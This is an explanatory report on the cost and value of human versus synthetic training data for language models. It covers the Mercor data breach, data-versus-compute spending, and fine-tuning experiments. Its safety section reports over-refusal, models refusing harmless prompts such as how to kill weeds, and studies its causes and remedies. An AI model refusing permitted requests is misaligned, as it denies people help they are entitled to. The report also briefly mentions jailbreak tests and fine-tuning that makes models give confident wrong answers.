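In March 2026, hackers put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor was among thousands of organizations affected. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the data stolen from Mercor came to about four terabytes. Roughly three terabytes were video interviews and identity documents, which Mercor had collected through checks that helped it keep out impostors. The names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people may have been exposed.

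Developers also worried that the data breach at Mercor might have exposed their training methods. Two people told WIRED that Meta had paused all work with Mercor indefinitely (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets*, 2026). Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, and Mercor tried to find them other work. OpenAI investigated the breach but continued its projects. It was unclear whether the exposed data would help a competitor.

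Meta's work with Mercor was still paused in July, according to 茄子. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers that month. Mercor's revenue kept rising, so its other orders more than made up for the loss of Meta's, but the contractors who lost their hours had no such protection.

Changing vendors doesn't remove the risk. In July 2025, two documents written for Surge's workers leaked, including a list of websites to use or avoid when training Anthropic's Claude. A developer can split its orders so that no vendor sees all of them, but it then has to pay set-up costs for each vendor. If preparing a second vendor cost $50,000, that would add $5 per item to an order of 10,000. For expert work at nearly $800 an item, this is a small price for a backup supplier, but each additional vendor is another place from which data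 can leak.

China's six leading AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data companies, including Surge, according to Contrary Research. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese model developers as customers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labeling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They divided the combined revenues of major data companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, by the estimated cost of the computing used to train that year's leading models, such as GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B.

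The two totals cover different things. Vendors' revenue includes preference comparisons, evaluations and work for customers that don't build leading language models. Scale's customers included General Motors, and Surge's have included the US Army. The computing total covers only final training runs and, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centers.

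A simple adjustment shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of vendors' revenue that paid for data for these particular models, and let k be the cost of all the computing used to develop them, as a multiple of the final runs. The ratio becomes

`R = 3.1 × s / k`

If less than about 32% of the revenue was for these models, their data cost less than the final runs alone. If the share was half and experiments brought the computing cost to three times that of the final runs, the data would have cost about half as much as the computing. The share and multiple in the second example are invented, but they show that the estimate cannot support the broad claim that developers spend more on human data than on computing.

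By contrast, the chief executive of Turing, a data vendor, says that AI companies spend 10% to 20% as much on data as on computing. This is also a rough figure from an interested party. The two estimates can both be right, because Turing's covers computing in general and Zhu and Kang's covers only final training runs.

Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute much of the increase to Mercor, whose annualized revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The 88-fold figure is hard to accept as growth in total spending. Scale and Surge together earned about $2.07 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would mean that the whole group earned only about $24 million in 2023. Mercor's extra $99 million could not have caused such an increase in a total measured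 in billions. The figure may be closer to an average of the companies' growth rates, which would count a tiny company as much as a large one.

Zhu and Kang assume data prices in their two case studies. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing for reinforcement learning. At $100 per example, human-made data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. Zhu and Kang put the cost of its data at about $60,000, or 167 times the computing cost.

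They point out that human data would still cost more than computing if their prices were ten times too high. But these are estimates of what it would cost to have people produce the data, not of what either developer spent. The computing figures also omit the cost of pretraining the models each project started from. The examples are better evidence that expert data can dominate the budget of a small fine-tuning project than that it dominates the cost of a leading model.

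### How much of the money still buys demonstrations

No published figure separates spending on demonstrations from spending on comparisons, rubrics, evaluations and simulated work environments. Even Mercor might not be able to separate them clearly from its own records, because an expert like Katya writes an ideal answer and its rubric as part of the same task.

Demonstrations may no longer be the main product. Contrary Research describes simulated environments as the product Surge markets most heavily, and reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a year. Foody's funding announcement promotes evaluations, post-training and environments but doesn't mention demonstrations, though post-training can include them.

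In a simulated environment, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) practices on copies of workplace software. A customer service environment might contain support tickets, customer histories, company policies and a program that scores how well the agent resolves each ticket. Palazzolo reports in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* that both companies have trained models to use software such as Salesforce and Zendesk. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice on.

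Experts help make these environments realistic. On some Mercor projects, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more emails, slides and financial forecasts. Other experts then write tasks set in that company, along with ideal answers and rubrics.

The ideal answers written for InstructGPT were its training data. On projects like Katya's, the ideal answer also helps the expert decide which criteria belong in the rubric, which a developer could then use to score thousands of the model's own attempts. A developer might therefore pay for many written answers without using any of them for SFT.

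Expert data may also become more expensive as models improve. One data worker with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week for prompts the model couldn't answer. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and one rubric a week was a good result. If the worker's hours and pay stayed the same, each rubric cost three or four times as much.

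## Fixed-budget experiments: human demonstrations, human comparisons or synthetic data

An expert's written answer can cost hundreds of dollars, while a language model can write one for a cent or two. Yet many experiments compare human and synthetic data by training on equal numbers of examples. A buyer with a fixed budget needs to know which kind teaches a model more per dollar, and that can be the kind that teaches less per example.

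In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google used reinforcement learning to train one assistant on people's preferences and another on a language model's preferences between the same pairs of answers. Human raters liked the two about equally, choosing the assistant trained on the model's preferences 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. The researchers estimated that each comparison cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from the model, so the same money would buy about 11 times as many from the model. Because the experiment used equal numbers of comparisons, it doesn't show whether the extra ones would have helped.

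A simple calculation shows how much better human examples have to be. Suppose a model's score rises by g points each time its training data doubles, and a human example costs R times as much as a synthetic one. The same budget buys R times as many synthetic examples, or log₂ R extra doublings. To win at equal cost, human examples must therefore be ahead at equal numbers by more than

`g × log₂ R`

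Honovich, Scialom and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Unnatural Instructions* (2022). Starting from 15 examples, they had an OpenAI model write 64,000 tasks with answers, at about $0.02 each. They then expanded the dataset by having a model rephrase the instructions, which cut the average cost per example to $0.01. They assumed that a human-written example would cost $0.50, the low end of a published estimate that left out the cost of designing the tasks.

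Honovich and colleagues then trained identical models on 64,000 examples of each kind. On new tasks from the collection that supplied the human examples, the model trained on human data scored 54.0 and the model trained on synthetic data scored 51.9. At these prices, the human data would have cost $32,000 and the synthetic data $1,280, which would buy only 2,560 human examples. Because human examples cost 25 times as much (R = 25), human data would keep its 2.1-point lead at equal cost only if each doubling of the data added less than about 0.45 points. Doublings evidently added more than that, because the synthetic data did better in the equal-cost comparison.

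The synthetic examples were cheap, but only 56.5% of a sample of 200 were fully correct. Counting only the correct ones raises the price from 2 cents per example to 3.5 cents, still a fourteenth of $0.50, but finding them would cost extra. For human work, the cheaper source can depend on whether cost is measured per usable label or per correct one. In Hartmann's pronoun study, the students were cheaper than the crowd per usable label, but the crowd was cheaper per correct label, at $59.82 per 100 against $85.13 for the students.

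The price of 2 cents also leaves out what OpenAI had already spent teaching its model to follow instructions. When the original GPT-3 wrote the answers instead, the score of a model trained on them fell from 44.2 to 4.1. GPT-3's answers often began correctly and then rambled.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a budget between SFT and preference data. They did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on four tasks, using DPO to train on the preference data.

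| Task | Answers for SFT | Preference data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posters' own summaries | People's comparisons | Win rate against a reference summary |
| Helpfulness | Model answers that people rated highly | Pairs of high-rated and low-rated answers | Win rate against a reference answer |
| Following instructions | Synthetic | Synthetic | IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions |
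| School math | GPT-4o's solutions, if correct | A small model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | GSM8K, a set of school math problems |

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and others used four smaller models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none went to SFT. The researchers counted a demonstration and a comparison as costing the same. They could ignore computing costs because fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a rented chip at $1.75.

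Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best share of preference data grew, often to three comparisons for every demonstration. The split could matter more than the size of the budget. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. Meta's decision to buy mostly comparisons once it had 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2 fits this pattern.

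Skipping SFT worked badly, especially in math. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15–20%. The pretrained model often answered math problems in a word or phrase, without showing any steps, and DPO alone kept it close to that style. A few demonstrations taught it to write out the steps, and training on comparisons could then improve those steps.

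In one test question, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

| Training | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that repeat the same line, with no answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
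| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 |

#### When demonstrations cost more than comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues also checked how prices change the best split between demonstrations and comparisons. They had paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison using GPT-4o, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, they cited estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They recalculated the results for price ratios from 10 to 1 down to 1 to 5. Under most of these ratios, preference data was still the better use of a larger budget after some initial SFT.

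Even so, a small share of the examples can take a large share of the money. If a fraction q of the examples are demonstrations, and each costs r times as much as a comparison, demonstrations account for this share of spending:

`q·r / (q·r + 1 − q)`

If one example in ten is a demonstration and the rest are comparisons, demonstrations take up 10% of the budget when both cost the same, 53% when a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, and 85% when it costs 50 times as much. A buyer who pays experts to write demonstrations and crowds to compare responses could therefore follow the advice to buy mostly comparisons and still spend most of the budget on demonstrations.

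The experiments are only indirect evidence about commissioned writing. Only the summarization task used human-written answers, which Reddit users had written for one another. GPT-4o judged two of the tasks, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The demonstrations were also fairly reliable. When Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt used hurried or error-filled ones, further training on comparisons with DPO helped little.

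### Human or synthetic data for the same money

In *Distill or Annotate?*, Kang, Xu and Ritter (2023) compared two ways of spending a fixed budget to train a small model. One was to buy more human labels, at $0.13 to $0.37 each. The other, distillation, was to rent computers to train a much larger model on the existing labels and then train the small model to copy it. Distillation was almost always better value, a pattern that later experiments repeated. In a fact-checking task that began with 1,000 human labels, spending another $150 on labels left accuracy at about 50%, while spending it on distillation raised accuracy to 72%.

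Spending far more on human labels sometimes closed the gap with distillation. In a fact-checking task that started with 5,000 labels, distillation reached 74.2% for another $101, while buying all the remaining labels reached 76.9% for $12,899. But in a paraphrase-writing task, more than $14,000 of human examples scored 69.3, while $245 of distillation scored 73.8. The large model being distilled still needed human examples to learn the task.

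Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, made a similar comparison for assistants. They trained three pretrained models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to give helpful answers and to summarize Reddit posts. They made the synthetic data for helpfulness as follows:

1. They gave a fine-tuned Llama model a random persona and had it write a short conversation ending in two alternative answers.
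2. Qwen-3-32B compared the two answers 32 times, in random order, and the majority decided which was better.
3. They trained each model on the better answer with SFT, then on the pair with DPO.

They used the human datasets in the same way, training on the preferred answer for SFT and on the pair for DPO. They estimated that a human example cost $1.30. A synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, nearly all of it for judging. For helpfulness, judging cost $1,053 and writing all the conversations cost $16.

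| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,803 | 5,154 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,215 | 20,618 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,039 | 51,546 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

For $100, a buyer who wants a more helpful model can get 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Models were scored by win rate, which is how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then leveled off. For Olmo, the win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, and the share of answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Developers can easily measure that share and treat a rise as a warning.

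On helpfulness, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human sources, barely improved on the untrained models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have matched synthetic data at a much lower budget. On summarization, human data did not match synthetic data for any of the models.

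#### Qwen's fall and recovery

Qwen could already summarize fairly well before any training. A small amount of human data made it worse.

| Human examples | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The model needed about 6,000 examples to return to its starting performance. Even with 12,000, it performed well below the level that synthetic data reached for a few hundred dollars. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. Olmo and Llama had almost no such skill to lose. A buyer would have rejected this human data after a $300 trial, and would have ended up with a worse model after spending $5,000.

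#### How far the result applies

The experiment provides little evidence about paying people to write, because the main human datasets consist mostly of model answers that people had compared. One source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit comments, did contain only human writing, and it did worst. Every model performed worse after training on it than before. Lee and colleagues had also found no meaningful improvement from it. But the commenters were not writing as an assistant, and Reddit votes reward jokes and early posts as well as helpful ones, so a vendor's demonstrations could do much better.

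The price of $1.30 is also a rough guess. Banerjee and colleagues divided a crowd-work bill of at least $60,000 by about 45,000 conversations in which people tried to make an Anthropic model misbehave. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five such conversations in 2021 and 2022, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). That is $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, but the experiment needed comparisons, not whole conversations. At Lee's estimate of $0.67 per comparison, the 10,000 human examples would cost $6,700. If the buyer also needs new conversations, the examples could cost far more. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that Mechanical Turk workers were paid $6.50 or $7.50 for each conversation with an assistant, or about $20 an hour. At $7 each, 10,000 conversations would cost $70,000.

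The synthetic price has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the cost of the human-written answers that helped teach the Llama model to act as an assistant. One cent is the right price for most buyers today, since someone else has already paid for those answers, but it doesn't show that a developer could have done without human demonstrations from the start.

The training method may have put the small human datasets at a disadvantage. Each model trained on its data twice, in batches of 16. The 76 human examples that $100 bought therefore produced about ten model updates during SFT, compared with more than 1,200 for the synthetic examples bought for the same amount. OpenAI went through InstructGPT's demonstrations 16 times. More passes might have improved the models trained on only a few human examples, so the results at $100 to $400 are weaker evidence against human data than they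 appear.

A language model also judged all the results. On 50 test cases per task, it agreed with each of two researchers 66% to 78% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness cases and 60% of the summaries, so the model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. A win rate near 88% leaves little room for improvement, and a test that had become too easy may partly explain the synthetic data's plateau on helpfulness.

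### Mixing the two

A buyer can also combine human and synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues tried spending $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% going to human examples. For helpfulness, spending 95% on human data still buys about 64,000 synthetic examples alongside 9,500 human ones. Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama on summarization, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and synthetic data alone won 72%. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from adding a model's preferences to people's.

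Two studies of more structured tasks found that mixing human and synthetic data does help. In *Optimizing Cost-Efficiency with LLM-Generated Training Data for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis*, Matta, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to mark cooking actions and their details, such as times and ingredients, in Japanese interviews. A human example cost about $8.70 and a fully synthetic one about $0.20. A mixture of the two worked best at every budget they tested from $200 to $1,600. With $1,600, spending 10% on synthetic data, for a total of about 165 human examples and 800 synthetic ones, brought a large improvement.

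They also had GPT-4 label the human conversations. Mixing those examples with fully human ones helped at small budgets, but human data alone became best at $3,200 for one part of the task and $6,400 for the other. GPT-4's labels contained errors that a larger supply of human labels could avoid. For instance, GPT-4 labeled "put" as mixing when the conversation made clear that the cook was putting chicken in to simmer.

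Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the number of training examples fixed and gradually replaced human ones with synthetic ones. They used eight datasets that involved checking claims or answering questions from a text. Replacing up to 90% usually reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. With 5,000 training examples, models did reliably better when 125 of the examples were human than when all were synthetic.

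These results may be compatible with the failed mixtures. Ashok and May's human examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, so a few could teach the model what counted as a correct answer in a particular dataset. When the test came from a different dataset, human data still helped, but a small amount no longer made such a large difference. Banerjee and colleagues also did not test the mixture that Ashok and May's work supports, a large synthetic dataset with a little human data added. At $1.30 each, 125 human examples would cost only $163. Until someone tests this mixture for assistants, a buyer has good reason to try it, with examples written for the exact job the model will do.

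### If a demonstration costs $50 or $500

All these experiments used cheap human data. An ordinary vendor's demonstration might cost about $50, and experts' work can cost $500 or more. To judge whether it is worth the price, a buyer can ask how many synthetic examples it would take to replace one human example. If the answer is k, the human example is better value when

`k > human price / synthetic price`

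Ashok and May estimated k by measuring how performance rose with more synthetic data, adding 200 human examples, and calculating how much synthetic data would have given the same improvement. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, matching the 200 human examples took an average of 17,671 more synthetic examples, or about 88 per human example. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it took about six per human example. Human examples for WANLI were therefore worth buying if they cost less than about 88 times as much as synthetic ones. The paper states this rule backwards, as if synthetic examples were the expensive ones.

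The table applies this reasoning to higher prices, using the helpfulness data's cost of $0.0102 per synthetic example. The last column uses the formula from the start of this section and assumes that each doubling of the data adds one point to the score.

| Price of a human example | Number $13,000 buys | $1.30 examples it must match | Synthetic examples it must match | Lead needed at equal numbers |
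|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 10,000 | 1 | 127 | 7.0 points |
| $50 | 260 | 38 | 4,902 | 12.3 points |
| $500 | 26 | 385 | 49,020 | 15.6 points |

If an expert's demonstration were worth only 88 synthetic ones, as on WANLI, it would be far too expensive at $50. Even the $1.30 example would cost slightly more than the synthetic ones it replaced. Human data became competitive on helpfulness at 10,000 demonstrations, which would cost $500,000 at $50 each and $5 million at $500.

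But this calculation assumes that more synthetic data keeps helping. Once it stops helping, no number of extra synthetic examples can replace a human one that teaches something new. On FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories, Ashok and May's formula gave about 1,400 synthetic examples as the equivalent of one human example. They advise against taking that number literally and suggest that human data may allow performance that synthetic data cannot reach. In that case, the price ratio no longer matters, and the buyer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the money.

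#### When experts have to check the synthetic answers

In specialist fields, a synthetic answer may also cost far more than a cent, because an expert has to check it. If an expert earning $85 an hour takes six minutes to check each answer, and 56.5% are correct, as in Honovich and colleagues' sample, each accepted synthetic answer costs about $15. A $50 human demonstration then costs only 3.3 times as much. For a $500 demonstration, checking the synthetic equivalent might take an hour, so each accepted answer would cost about $150 and the ratio would stay the same.

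Under those conditions, a human demonstration would need to be as useful as just over three checked synthetic ones. An expert could plausibly write one that useful for a problem the model usually gets wrong, since the synthetic answers that pass the check will mostly be to problems the model can already solve. Where a program can check the answers, as with much code and math, the price of a synthetic demonstration stays close to a cent and the case for human writing is much weaker.

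#### The improvement that would repay the cost

Suppose synthetic data has leveled off and the buyer is considering N human demonstrations at c dollars each. The model will answer M questions in the field, and each answer that changes from wrong to right is worth v dollars. The accuracy gain needed to cover the cost is

`N·c / (M·v)`

Take 1,000 demonstrations and a value of $1 for each corrected answer.

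| Questions the model will answer | Gain needed at $50 each | Gain needed at $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 percentage points | 50 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| 100 million | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |

A large developer can therefore justify paying expert prices for a gain that a small company could not afford. A small company might still buy expert demonstrations if each mistake is expensive. If a corrected answer is worth $100, as it might be in law or engineering, the $500 demonstrations would pay for themselves by raising accuracy by only half a percentage point over a million questions.

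## Safety and honesty: what the demonstrations bought teach a model

Besides affecting how many questions a model answers correctly, demonstrations teach it which requests to refuse and how confidently to state a fact. Buying more demonstrations can make the model worse at either.

### How many refusals a model needs

A model fine-tuned only on helpful answers will often help with harmful requests too. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and gave it malicious instructions, such as a request for illegal ways to make money. Of the first 50 answers they read, 44 were unsafe.

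The researchers then trained new copies with 100 to 2,000 safety demonstrations added to the same 20,000 examples. They took questions that people had written to provoke an Anthropic model and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe answers, mostly refusals, which they reviewed by hand. GPT-3.5-turbo also reworded the questions as instructions, so "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. Because a model wrote the answers, the experiment shows what refusals teach a model but not whether people would write better ones.

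The answers became less harmful with the first 100 safety demonstrations and much less harmful with 500 to 1,000, which made up only 2% to 5% of the training set. General ability barely changed. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 was 30% without safety data and 31% to 34% with it.

But the copy trained on 2,000 safety demonstrations responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resemble dangerous ones. This problem, known as over-refusal or exaggerated safety, did not show up in the general tests. At the invented vendor's $40.63 per accepted answer, going from 500 demonstrations to 2,000 would cost the buyer another $61,000 and would also make the model less useful.

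The exact numbers won't apply to every dataset. With 50 test prompts, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Bianchi and colleagues also suspect that their training set had too few harmless requests that looked dangerous, so a better mix could perhaps have included more refusals without making the model overcautious.

When the researchers trained a model on the original questions instead of the reworded instructions, it complied with harmful instructions more often. Asking models for their opinions was a poor test of safety, because even the model without safety training would disagree with a hateful claim when asked about it, then write an argument for it when told to. A buyer therefore needs safety demonstrations and tests that phrase requests in several ways.

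### Why the wording of a refusal matters

Most refusals in this dataset began with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and then gave a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the stock sentence causes over-refusal. They combined 1,024 Alpaca examples with 256 of Bianchi's safety examples, had a model rewrite the refusals in several forms, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version.

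| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered, on two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 2% and 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Refusal in one of 15 wordings, then a reason | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason, with the stock refusal at the end | 60% | 2% and 4% |
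| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the specific request | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Removing the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts the model answered. The "Thank you for asking!" version did almost as badly as the stock refusal, so much of the problem seems to come from starting every safety answer the same way. SFT trains the model to predict that opening, and the model may need only a word such as "kill" in the prompt to do so. Once it has written an apology, it goes on to refuse.

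Kim and Kim tested this link by adding the stock refusal only to training answers whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. When they chose a different word, it still answered at least 88% of them. The result for "money" was less clear, because the model answered fewer harmless "money" questions whichever word they chose.

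Leaving out the refusal sentence may make a model slightly less safe. In the same experiment with Mistral-7B, the share of harmful requests the model answered on one test rose from 0% to 6% with reasons alone and to 8% with request-specific reasons. On four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the reason-only versions of both models did about as well as the standard ones.

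LIMA favored a uniform style for general answers, but uniform wording appears to be a risk in refusals. A buyer could ask annotators to skip the stock sentence and explain what is harmful about the particular request. A group of writers might also vary their wording without being told to, unless the guidelines gave them a template. These experiments did not compare human-written refusals with model-written ones, so the advantage of using human writers is only an inference.

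#### Why correct labels are not enough

Over-refusal can persist even when the training set includes harmless lookalikes with correct, helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the gradients, which give the direction in which each example pushes the model's parameters. For a harmless prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. One training step on harmful prompts changes m by about

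`η · g_harmful · (g_refuse − g_help)`

where η is the learning rate, g_harmful is the gradient from the harmful prompts, and the other two are the gradients for refusing the harmless prompt and for answering it. The product is positive if learning to refuse harmful prompts resembles learning to refuse the harmless one more than it resembles learning to answer it. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful prompts were also very similar to one another, so their effects added up.

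Their remedy removes the part of each harmless lookalike's gradient that lies along the main refusal directions. It also trains the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts more distinctly. This reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more than the next-best method, in relative terms, without reducing safety. Similar gradients are a plausible mechanism for over-refusal, but their similarity alone does not prove that they cause most of it.

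A buyer can also reduce over-refusal by changing the data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes adding risky-looking prompts with helpful answers as the most straightforward remedy. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models were more likely to refuse harmless requests close in meaning to phrases associated with refusal in the training data. Adding harmless examples matched to those phrases substantially reduced over-refusal. Meta had already found that the mix of dangerous prompts and harmless lookalikes mattered for Llama 3. An order for 500 refusals should therefore include helpful answers to similar but harmless requests.

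### Facts the model doesn't know

A demonstration can be correct and still make a model less honest. Suppose an expert answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". A model that never learned this fact in pretraining has no basis for the answer, but SFT still trains it to give one. After enough such examples, it may learn to produce a specific answer whether or not it knows one.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea with Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions based on Wikidata. To measure what the pretrained model knew, they first asked it each question using ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model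 on equal numbers of examples from each category and tested them on different facts.

| Before fine-tuning, the model's most likely answer was | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Never right, but some random samples were | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
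| Never right, and neither were any samples | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last column is the most worrying because it covers test questions the pretrained model had always answered correctly. The model still answered 95.6% of them correctly at the best stopping point, but after 50 passes over unknown facts it got almost half of them wrong. Learning the training examples made the model worse at using what it already knew, even though the examples were true.

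In datasets that mixed known and unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship:

`accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U`

Accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional tenth of the dataset that consists of examples the model has learned but whose facts it didn't know before training. The effect also spread to other kinds of facts, so learning new facts about places could lead to errors about who founded a company.

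The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, usually after five to ten passes, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the dataset made almost no difference. The harm came from training beyond that point. InstructGPT may have learned some unfamiliar facts during its 16 passes over the demonstrations, but no experiment has tested that.

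#### Stopping early, filtering or admitting ignorance

A developer can stop training early, but a dataset with many kinds of tasks may have no single best stopping point. Developers can also filter out unknown facts, which protected the model in Gekhman's experiment without lowering its accuracy. But filtering removes a chance to teach the model to admit ignorance, so the researchers also took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know".

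| Training answers for unknown facts, with early stopping | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model's share of right answers fell by about seven percentage points, and its share of wrong answers fell by about 35. Most users would probably accept that trade for medical questions, but perhaps not for a quiz. Longer training also harmed this model less than the one trained on the facts. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%, while the other model's accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

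Gekhman and colleagues used one model and very short answers, and they measured hallucination, meaning confident false statements, through test accuracy. We can therefore only infer the effect on the long answers that annotators write for assistants. Other studies support this inference. Gekhman and colleagues cite Ghosal and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than those fine-tuned on obscure ones. Lin and colleagues found that training on answers written with the help of retrieved documents made a model less factual, possibly because the documents introduced new facts.

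*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from a study by Sun and colleagues. After a model learned new facts, it became more likely to produce names from those facts even in unrelated contexts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took this problem into account for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

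This is a problem for buyers who ask experts for prompts that the model gets wrong, as on some Mercor projects. Training on an ideal answer may teach the model a better approach if it failed because it reasoned badly, but may teach it to guess if it failed because it lacked a fact. A buyer can check whether the model lacks a fact by asking for it many times before training. If the model never produces it, the buyer could include a source in the prompt or use the expert's answer only to write a rubric. Gekhman's results suggest these precautions, but the experiment did not test them.

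### Constitutional AI: principles in place of harm labels

People can also teach over-refusal through preference comparisons. Anthropic's early assistant often avoided controversial questions because crowd workers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the workers' judgments of harm with a short list of written principles. The method works as follows:

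1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app.
2. The developers have the model criticize its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite it. The new answer advises against hacking because it invades the neighbor's privacy. They repeat this step up to four times.
3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
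4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chooses the better one according to a principle.
5. The developers train a reward model on these choices and on people's judgments of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

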